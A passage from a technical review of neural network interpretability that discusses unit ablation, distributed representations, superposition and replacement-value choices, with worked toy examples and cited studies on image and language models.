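| Random | 60.5% | 66.9% | 36.2% |
| Largest average output | 60.3% | 67.0% | 36.2% |
| Largest difference between HellaSwag and random texts | 42.8% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

Removing the units with the largest average output barely changed accuracy, while removing those with the largest difference lowered it by 17.8 points on average. As in the vision transformers described earlier, a strong response was a poor sign of importance. But the units with the largest difference were not specific to HellaSwag. Removing them lowered accuracy by 34.3 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 14.0 on HellaSwag. They may be needed for answering questions in general. None of the six benchmarks measures anything like accuracy on one class of pictures.

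The researchers did not establish that the units with the largest average output were constant. Some may have been unread, because the model multiplies each output by a second number, called a gate, before passing it on. A large output has no effect if its gate is close to zero. The result also does not extend to larger groups of strongly active units. Removing the 0.8% of units with the largest output in every layer changed the model's loss 159 times as much as removing equally many units from the middle of the ranking.

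## The view that the class is represented across many units at once

A layer may represent a class in the relation between several units' activations, so that no single unit identifies the class. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Asking which single unit is essential may then be the wrong question, because the network depends on a combination of units.

The simplest combination is a direction, a list u of weights with one number per unit. The activation along it is

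u · z = u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + …

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all others. Every classifier described so far uses directions in its last layer, since each class score is w_i · z plus a bias. The dispute is about whether single units are more meaningful than other directions, and whether classification depends on particular units.

### Two matching units that are both essential

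Take an invented network with two units whose activations are

a = s + d, b = s

Here s can be thought of as the brightness of the picture. It takes each whole-number value from 1 to 9 equally often for cats and dogs, while d is 0.5 for cats and 0 for dogs. The network answers "cat" if a − b − 0.25 is positive. That value is 0.25 for every cat and −0.25 for every dog, so the network labels every picture correctly.

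The two units correlate at exactly 1 within each class and at 0.995 over all pictures, so by the usual measure b looks like a copy of a. But with equal numbers of cats and dogs, setting either unit to zero leaves accuracy at 50%. Without b, the output is a − 0.25, which is always positive, so the network classifies every picture as a cat. Without a, the output is −b − 0.25, which is always negative, so it classifies every picture as a dog. Holding a unit at its average instead of zero helps little. Accuracy is 55.6% with b held at 5 and 50% with a held at 5.25.

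A new threshold on one unit doesn't help much either. Unit a has activations of 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5 for cats, and 1, 2 and so on up to 9 for dogs. A threshold between 5 and 5.5 correctly classifies five of the nine cat values and five of the nine dog values, or 55.6% overall, and no other threshold does better.

| | Unit a | Unit b | Direction a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on cats, dogs | 5.5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.5, 0 |
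| R (variation within classes over variation between them) | 107 | Infinite | 0 |
| Class selectivity | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Best accuracy with one threshold | 55.6% | 50% | 100% |

Matching units can therefore both be essential. The small difference between them indicates the class, so neither unit alone is enough to tell the classes apart. This reason doesn't apply to the copies with weights of 10 and −8, each of which contained all the information needed.

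That difference is easy to overlook, because a principal component analysis of the two units would put 99.8% of the variance into one component, close to a + b, which separates the classes no better than a does. Anyone who discarded the remaining 0.2% as noise would lose the component that distinguishes the classes. The example requires a large variation within classes that both units share, so it cannot occur in a layer that has fully collapsed.

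### Selective units are not the ones whose loss hurts most

One way to test whether trained networks resemble this example is to check whether the units that respond most selectively to a class are also the ones whose removal most harms classification. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, did this for three networks: a small fully connected one for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They used the class selectivity index described earlier, which they adapted from neuroscience. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in the loss on test pictures.

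They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking units by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by the damage done when they are removed, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. It was 0.095 on MNIST, where many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

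The negative relation between selectivity and damage on CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from early layers. In later layers, where one would look for class detectors, the two were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues found that units in early layers were less selective and that removing them did more damage, so pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the negative relation.

They point out that the selectivity index can miss information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low. They therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about all the classes together, but it predicted the damage from removing a unit no better than selectivity did. Networks trained with batch normalisation had feature maps that were less selective but carried more mutual information, and these networks were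 better at withstanding the removal of many maps.

But the loss is an average over all classes, so these low correlations are compatible with the large losses in single classes that Zhou and colleagues found. The correlations are evidence only that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance.

Morcos and colleagues also linked reliance on single units to how well a network classifies new pictures. They trained some networks on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed increasing numbers of units in random order. The memorising networks lost accuracy sooner than the others, and were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units.

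The pattern also held for networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. This could be because each class is represented across many units, or because several units hold copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues note that a memorising network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies. Consistent with this, their networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, the memorising networks deteriorated much faster.

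### Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α S

where S is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. A negative α makes selectivity costly, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

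The table gives results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | Raised | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third raised accuracy by two points, and reducing it to a third of its usual value did not lower it. Accuracy fell once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could divide the mean selectivity by 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by about 20 with a loss of around 2%. A VGG16 lost about 1% when they divided its selectivity by ten. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and in ResNet18 it did so even at the smallest α they tried.

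A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from individual units to other directions in activation space. A rotation, for example, could mix two selective units into two unselective ones. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways, first with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty only caused a rotation, a penalised network should differ from an ordinary one no more than two penalised networks differ from each other. It differed significantly more at every α tested except the weakest one for ResNet18.

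They also searched each layer for the direction with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity along all directions, not just along single units. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength. The class has to be readable in these layers for the output layer to work, and the networks may well have moved selectivity there from single units to combinations of units.

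A unit with a low index can also still carry information about the class. For example, a unit might average 10.1 on cats and 10 on dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each class. Its selectivity is only 0.005, but its R is 0.04, and a threshold at 10.05 would separate the classes almost perfectly. Adding a constant to a unit's activation lowers its selectivity without removing any information. Canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by added constants and rotations, so constants alone cannot explain the differences Leavitt and Morcos found. Still, the experiment provides more evidence about how strongly units prefer a class than about how uniformly they respond to it.

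This result shows only that a network can learn the task with unselective units. A network trained in the usual way may still depend on the selective units it happened to learn, and the evidence on that point is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Amjad and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Duplicated units would produce this disagreement, since removing one copy at a time reveals little.

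### Faces: units that all carry identity without being copies

A face-recognition network is a clearer example of a code spread across a whole layer. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, and the network recognises a face by comparing their activations between pictures. They tested it on about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people.

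The identity of the person pictured explained an average of 69.1% of the variance in a unit's activation, and the lowest of the 512 values was 65.7%. For the average unit, R, the ratio of variation within a person to variation between people, was about 0.45. With about six pictures per person, a unit that carried no information about identity would reach roughly 16% by chance, far below all 512 units.

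This result could arise because the units repeat one another or because each contributes something different. To find out which, Parde and colleagues correlated every pair of units over all the pictures. The correlations centred on zero, and 95% of them were below 0.17 in absolute value. At 0.17, one unit accounts for only 3% of another's variance, so these units were not copies of one another.

They then deleted units at random, 50 times for each number of units kept, and measured how well the remaining units could match faces. The score is the chance that the network's responses to two pictures of the same person are more alike than its responses to two pictures of different people. Guessing would score 0.5.

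| Units kept | Chance of ranking the pairs correctly |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

No particular unit is essential here, although the units are not duplicates of one another. They all add the same kind of evidence, and 512 of them provide far more than the test requires. Units with low pairwise correlations can still be redundant if one is a combination of several others. Parde and colleagues found most of the information about identity in the first 150 or so of the layer's 512 principal components, which suggests some such redundancy. They also deleted units only from the final comparison, so the deletions did not affect any later layer.

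The same 512 units carried gender much more thinly. Gender explained 0.45% of a unit's variance on average and never more than 4.1%. Yet a linear classifier using all the units got the gender right for 91.1% of pictures of people it had not seen in training. Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Let δ_i be the difference between the two group means on unit i, divided by the unit's standard deviation within a group. If the units vary independently within each group and follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of

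Φ(D/2), where D² = Σ δ_i²

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A unit with 0.45% of its variance due to gender has a δ of about 0.13, which gives 53% accuracy alone. Sixteen such units would give about 61%, and 512 would give about 94%, close to what Parde and colleagues measured. A researcher who examined the units singly would probably have dismissed all of them.

The camera's viewpoint accounted for even less of a unit's variance, at 0.2%. Estimates of viewpoint from all the units were off by 7.35 degrees on average, but estimates from 32 units were no better than guessing. So "distributed" describes how a layer encodes one particular property, and the same layer can encode different properties in different ways. Any handful of units is enough to recognise identity fairly well, gender becomes gradually harder to determine as units are deleted, and an accurate estimate of viewpoint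 needs nearly half of the layer.

Parde and colleagues conclude that units are arbitrary axes and that meaning belongs to directions. That is plausible for this layer, because a linear layer or a comparison of angles works equally well after any rotation. In earlier layers, however, a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training may align meaningful directions with units. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units from a scene classifier, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units, so the units in that network were not arbitrary axes.

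### More features than units

A network might also spread information over many units because it has more to represent than it has units. *Feature* here means a property of the input, such as the presence of snow or fur. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents d features and d is larger than m, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call this superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe the standard model, which comes from a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues. The activations are

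h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the picture and w_i its direction.

For example, two units can hold three features if the directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies h by that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. (The two units themselves have no ReLU, so they can be negative.)

| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for snow, fur, wheels |
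|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Snow and fur | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are perfect because the ReLU removes the negative values that the overlap produces. When two are present, each reading falls by half, and when all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures. Shi and colleagues report that a ReLU can recover two sparse features stored in a single dimension almost perfectly, while a purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

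Setting unit 2 to zero leaves snow intact but makes fur and wheels indistinguishable, with readings of 0.25 for both. Unit 2 is essential for both features, although it isn't a detector for either. If a network stores its features this way, removing one unit damages several of them, and the affected classes may have nothing recognisable in common.

The directions that represent classes sometimes have to overlap. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the class directions cannot all be perpendicular. A network with 512 units and only ten classes does not have this constraint on its class directions.

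### Evidence from image networks

The usual sign of superposition is a polysemantic unit, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examines a model that processes pictures and text. The paper reports units that respond to several different visual features but not to a picture with none of them, and calls this strong evidence of superposition.

Units that respond to several things are not enough to establish superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, which requires overlapping directions from which a later step can recover each feature. Rotating perpendicular directions also makes every unit respond to several things, even with no shortage of units, as in the rotated class means of the neural-collapse example. Such polysemantic units can even appear when a network has spare capacity. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each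 of these causes contributes in a trained model.

People also see patterns too readily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators found a common theme in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a single coordinate, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. A convincing theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence for either a unit or a direction.

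Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored interpretability with a formula instead of annotators. For any direction, they took the five pictures with the highest activation and averaged the similarity between each pair, using an existing measure of perceived similarity. In the early layers of a ResNet50, this score agreed moderately well with people's choices in an earlier experiment. They then used it to compare the 256 units of an early layer, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, with directions found by K-means, an algorithm that groups pictures with similar activations and takes the centre of each group.

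These directions scored higher than the single units, and higher than directions found by several other methods. The advantage was greatest for simple colour similarity and smaller for category similarity. Part of this advantage may be built into the method, since K-means groups pictures that the layer already responds to similarly. The result also held with only 128 directions, fewer than the layer has units. Klindt and colleagues call their findings consistent with superposition, but a rotation of perpendicular features would fit them as well. They didn't remove the directions to test whether classification depends on them.

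Adversarial images provide other evidence. If class directions overlap, many tiny changes to a picture can add up along the direction of a wrong class. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Stevinson and colleagues in which small artificial networks with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks on them succeeded. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the narrower the layer before the output, the more closely the pattern of successful attacks matched the overlap between classes.

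In ordinary image networks, it is unclear how superposition relates to robustness. Gorton and Lewis found that more robust versions of ResNet18 had activations that were easier to reconstruct from a few learned directions, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues counted features differently and found that the number of features can rise with robustness. Both measurements depend on the method used to recover the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link feature overlap to vulnerability, but that the role of overlap in deep networks in general is unresolved.

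### Language-model circuits made of single units

By the mid-2020s, researchers studying language models usually assumed that single units were the wrong thing to study. They commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list, and study those directions instead. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this extra step may be unnecessary.

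They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The task was to continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Let m be the model's preference for the correct form of the verb over the wrong one. For a circuit C,

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

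where "nothing intact" means that every unit is held at its average. Completeness is the same fraction with C held at its average and everything else intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it is enough for the behaviour and the rest of the model cannot replace it.

To choose the units, Arora and colleagues scored each one by how much its activation changes when the subject switches between singular and plural, multiplied by its estimated effect on m. They estimated this effect with RelP, a method that treats every non-linear step as a fixed multiplication, so one backward pass through the model is enough. They selected units on 300 sentence pairs per template and tested them on 40 others.

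In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feed-forward units, a circuit of about 200 units was almost perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits built from the directions of a sparse autoencoder need about as many directions. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of each feed-forward block, where the units' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times as large.

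In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 units, and the researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single unit in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

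This is good evidence that some units in a large model have an identifiable role that the model depends on. It is still partly compatible with the distributed view, because 200 units are a population and no test showed that each of them is needed. The tasks were also narrow, and results from language models may not apply to image classifiers. Subject-verb agreement is a choice between two forms, while a class such as "bedroom" covers pictures with little in common.

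A follow-up from October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski), supports part of the claim. It studied 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Transcoders are trained to imitate a whole feed-forward layer with a longer list of sparsely active features. In late layers, features whose incoming and outgoing weights both pointed almost the same way as those of one unit made up about half of all activity or more. Such features were much rarer in early layers.

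Transcoder features that matched a unit were more dependable than those that did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes, each twice from different random starting weights. At most sizes, most of the features that appeared in both runs matched a unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features that matched a known group of arithmetic units lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features that did not match a unit were often still close to their random starting values, so many of the directions that researchers had preferred to units may be products of the training method.

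However, their results support single units only at high activations. A common theme was about as easy to recognise in the inputs that most strongly activated a unit as in those that most strongly activated a transcoder feature, but units did noticeably worse when the inputs came from their whole activation range. For common two-word phrases, the phrase was the strongest example for the feature that best detected it in 75.6% of cases, but almost never for the best unit. This weakness matters more here than it does for circuits, because a claim that a unit responds steadily to a class covers all examples of the class, including those that activate the unit moderately.

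One of their examples resembles the cat and dog network with two units. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three units in one layer became active, and all three also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four units each, and some of these responded only to red.

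## What does removing a unit show?

Recording activations alone cannot show which units a network depends on. If two units have nearly identical activations, the network may need only one of them, or it may need both because the small difference between them determines the class. Removing units is a more direct test, but the result also depends on what value replaces the removed activation, which other units remain and how later layers respond.

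### The steps of an ablation test

To test whether a class depends on a set of units, a researcher

1. chooses the units, using different pictures from those in the test;
2. chooses a value to hold each unit at;
3. runs the intact network on test pictures of every class;
4. runs the same pictures again with the units held at their replacement values and all weights unchanged;
5. subtracts the accuracies, class by class;
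6. repeats the removal with many random sets of as many units from the same layer.

If a set of units is no different from 19 random sets, it still has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most damaging of the 20 to remove. With 99 random sets, the chance is 1 in 100.

Removing a unit changes accuracy only through pictures that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose that, out of 200 cat pictures, ten go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

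Removing a unit can change the probability of the correct class without changing the predicted label, but this probability and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed whole blocks of many units from a family of image classifiers. In one case, the average probability of the correct class rose while accuracy fell. They therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 scores, which stays the same if all scores grow or shrink together.

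### Zero, the mean and values from other pictures

The usual replacement values are zero, the unit's mean and the activation the unit had on another picture picked at random. Researchers call the last of these resample ablation. If μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over all pictures, the average squared change in its activation is

- zero: σ² + μ²
- mean: σ²
- resampling: 2σ²

In the five-unit network, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, unit 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Replacing it with zero gives an average squared change of 2, replacing it with its mean gives 1, and resampling gives 2. For unit 4, which is constant, replacement with zero gives 16, and the other two methods give 0.

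Holding a unit at its mean always gives the smallest average squared change in its output, but not always the least damage. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, holding them either at zero or at their means. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments. One possible reason is that the mean can be an unusual value. If a unit's output is 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Holding it at zero changes its output on only one of the ten pictures, while holding it at 1 changes its output on all of them. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they warned that holding a unit at a very unlikely value would probably cause a drastic loss.

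Studies of language models have tended to find that setting a unit to zero does more harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a cut-down model had to keep more components to stay accurate when zeros replaced the rest. The paper's explanation is that all components of a transformer add their outputs to a shared hidden state, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components an input unlike any they had in training. Massive activations, which serve as constants, are an extreme case.

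In the comparison by Li and Janson on GPT-2 small, the best constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling for the median component. By this measure, resampling was less harmful than zero but more harmful than the mean. There is a mathematical reason why resampling cannot beat the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss with the component held at a, and let A be the random value that resampling puts in its place. Then

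E[g(A)] ≥ min g(a)

because an average is never lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from resampling must come from misleading values, since the constant also removes all information about the input.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), proposed holding each unit at its most common value. They removed random halves of the attention units from three language models and a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of resampling.

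| Model | Intact | Most common value | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

In the vision transformer (ViT Base), the three constants did about equally well, and the choice of units mattered far more than the choice of constant. Resampling did worse in all four models, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the substitute activations from random pixels or artificial text, not from ordinary examples. Kousar and Zia used real pictures, and in their smallest network resampling was significantly worse than the mean for seven of the 12 blocks and significantly better for none.

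The mean for a uniform unit has to include pictures from other classes. If unit 1 of the five-unit network is at 2 on every cat, its mean over cats is also 2, and holding it there changes nothing on cat pictures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids a similar problem in language models by averaging over altered versions of the task's inputs. Some studies instead replace each activation with its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson point out that suitable matches can be hard or impossible to find. A photograph of a cat, for example, has no obvious match that differs only in showing a dog.

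### Removing units from the five-unit network

The table shows the cat score after each removal, first for cats and then for dogs. The network answers "cat" if the score is positive.

| Units removed | Held at zero: cat, dog | Held at mean: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, −1.5 | 2.5, −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5, −1.5 | 2.5, −1.5 |
| 4 | −1.5, −5.5 | 2.5, −1.5 |
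| 5 | 2.5, −1.5 | 2.5, −1.5 |

Removing unit 1, 3 or 5 alone changes no label. Removing units 1 and 2 together makes cats and dogs indistinguishable, but the errors depend on the replacement value. The network labels every picture a dog if the units are replaced with zeros, and a cat if they are replaced with their means of 1. A researcher who tested only cats would therefore conclude that the pair is essential when using zeros but unnecessary when using means.

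The gap between the two scores is more informative than accuracy on cats. Removing units 1 and 2 reduces the gap from 4 to 0 with either replacement value. Zeroing unit 4 makes the network miss every cat but leaves the gap at 4, and changing the threshold from 0 to −3.5 would make every label correct again. Measuring the gap is reliable only in the last hidden layer, because in earlier layers a constant shift can switch later ReLU units on or off and so destroy information.

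Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on a single scale. Let a be a unit's activation on an input, a′ its activation on a matched input of the other class, and v the replacement value. The dose is

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the classes, and −1 gives it the other class's value. Zeroing unit 1 is a dose of −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, because zero is the unit's normal value for dogs. Zeroing therefore turns the unit's evidence for "cat" into evidence for "dog" rather than removing it. If a unit is at 5 on cats and 1 on dogs, zeroing it is a dose of −1.5 for cats and 1.5 for dogs, because zero is even further from the cat value than the dog value is.

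Resampling unit 1 alone can cause errors in the five-unit network. Half of the dog pictures receive a cat's activation, 2, which raises their score from −1.5 to 0.5, so the network mislabels them. It labels all the dogs correctly when unit 1 is held at zero or at its mean, so the errors come from false evidence for "cat", not from the loss of unit 1's information.

### Comparing a removal with an equally large disturbance

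Kousar and Zia designed a stricter control than a random set. It disturbs the network by exactly as much as the real removal does. Let x be the list of a block's outputs and x̄ the list of their means. Mean ablation adds

Δ = x̄ − x

to the output. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order. If the real removal lowers one channel by 3 and raises another by 1, the shuffled version makes these changes in two other channels. Any difference in damage must then come from where the changes fall among the channels, and so from what the block had computed.

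In the smallest MambaVision network, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to 0.016 points. Most of the loss in this network therefore reflects how sensitive a position is to any disturbance.

The control did show differences in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. In five of its 12 layers, the real removal did significantly more damage than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points, and in two it did significantly less. In the first layer, the real removal caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled one a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move a large change into a channel that normally varies little, so this control can do too much damage. Kousar and Zia therefore added another control that keeps each channel's change in place but flips some of the signs. The result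 for MambaVision held under this control.

Removing a block from MambaVision also does little damage, which leaves little room for a difference. The share of the damage that depended on the block's content was about as large as in Swin-T, another transformer. For single units, the equivalent control would make the same change on each picture to a random unit in the same layer. This would be a stricter test than setting a random, possibly inactive unit to zero.

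### Necessary units and sufficient units

Removing a set of units tests whether it is necessary, and removing all the other units tests whether it is sufficient. In the five-unit network, when removed units are replaced with zeros, unit 4 is necessary for labeling cats correctly but not sufficient, because alone it gives a cat a score of −1.5. Units 1 and 4 together are sufficient to label every picture correctly, as are units 2 and 4. When removed units are replaced with their means instead, unit 1 or unit 2 alone is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

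Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on single predictions of a small language model. Removing 13 chosen components (feed-forward units or attention channels) changed the predicted word, but removing 13 random ones did not. Yet just eight components were enough to produce the word with all the others set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions.

A prediction can depend on more components than are needed to produce it. Keeping only eight components also removes all those that lower the word's score, and in this model their total effect was 20 times the net contribution to the word. Without them, a few components that raise the score can be enough. Oskin also removed components only at the position of the predicted word, so the eight could still use everything the model had computed at earlier positions.

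Removing several units together can reduce accuracy by much more than their separate losses combined. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision network, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Across three sizes of the network and two types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Disturbances in several blocks can also reinforce one another when no content is lost. To measure this effect, Kousar and Zia shuffled the changes in the same way in all blocks of a stage, and the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5.

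For pairs of blocks, the same control explained most of the extra damage. Of the four pairs with the largest extra damage, only one was significantly worse than its shuffled version.

### Why nobody tests every set

A layer with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets to remove. For 20 units that is about a million, and for 512 it is about 10¹⁵⁴. Testing only small sets is still slow. Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to run one network on 50,000 pictures. At that rate, testing all 130,816 pairs in a layer of 512 units would take six months, and testing all triples would take 85 years.

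Greedy search, which Zhou and colleagues used on their scene classifier, needs far fewer runs. It repeatedly removes whichever remaining unit does the most damage, so choosing ten units out of 512 takes 5,075 runs. But in the five-unit network, when removed units are replaced by their means, no single removal changes a label, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing the first unit. A search based on the gap between scores would succeed, because removing unit 1 narrows the gap from 4 to 2 and removing unit 2 as well closes it.

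Shapley values, an idea from game theory, instead give each unit its average contribution over all sets. Let N be the set of n units and v(S) the accuracy with only the units in S intact. The value of unit i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the same as restoring the units one at a time in random order and averaging the gain in accuracy when unit i returns.

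When removed units are replaced with zeros, the five-unit network classifies cats correctly once unit 4 and at least one of units 1 and 2 are restored. These three units can be restored in six orders. Restoring unit 4 makes the classification correct in four of them, and restoring unit 1 or unit 2 does so in one each. The table gives the values for each replacement and the class it affects.

| Unit | Held at zero: accuracy on cats | Held at mean: accuracy on dogs |
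|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values give units 1 and 2 credit that single removals miss. They also depend as much on the replacement value as any other measure, and when removed units are replaced with zeros, the constant unit 4 gets the highest value. If there were more copies of unit 1, they would share the credit, so a unit with a low value may be weak or may be one of many copies. For large layers, researchers can estimate the values from a sample of random removal orders, but each order still takes one run per unit. Most of these runs use networks with many units missing, where a unit may contribute in ways it never does in the intact network.

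### Compensation by later layers

Removing a unit can have little effect because later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose an early unit adds 5 points to the cat score directly, but also causes a later unit to subtract 3. If we set the early unit to zero and hold the later one fixed, the score falls by 5. If we let the later unit change, it stops subtracting, which compensates for 3 of those points, and the score falls by only 2.

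According to Ahmad and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 such compensation between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to normalisation, which rescales whatever remains after the removal, and partly to a few late units that normally counteract an earlier component and stop when it is gone. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

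Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers changed the activation of these units in steps and measured how much later units and other directions contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution of direction r followed a straight line,

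E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is its contribution at a dose of zero and γ_r the effect of the dose. If γ_r is negative, r works against the earlier units and its opposition weakens as their signal does.

Of the 81 directions that the earlier units could influence, 68 responded clearly to the dose, and 52 of these worked against the earlier units. If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. The responses instead followed straight lines, which suggests that the opposition is already present in the intact model and removal only makes it visible. But this was a single task, and the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share that works against the earlier units may be very different for other tasks or directions.

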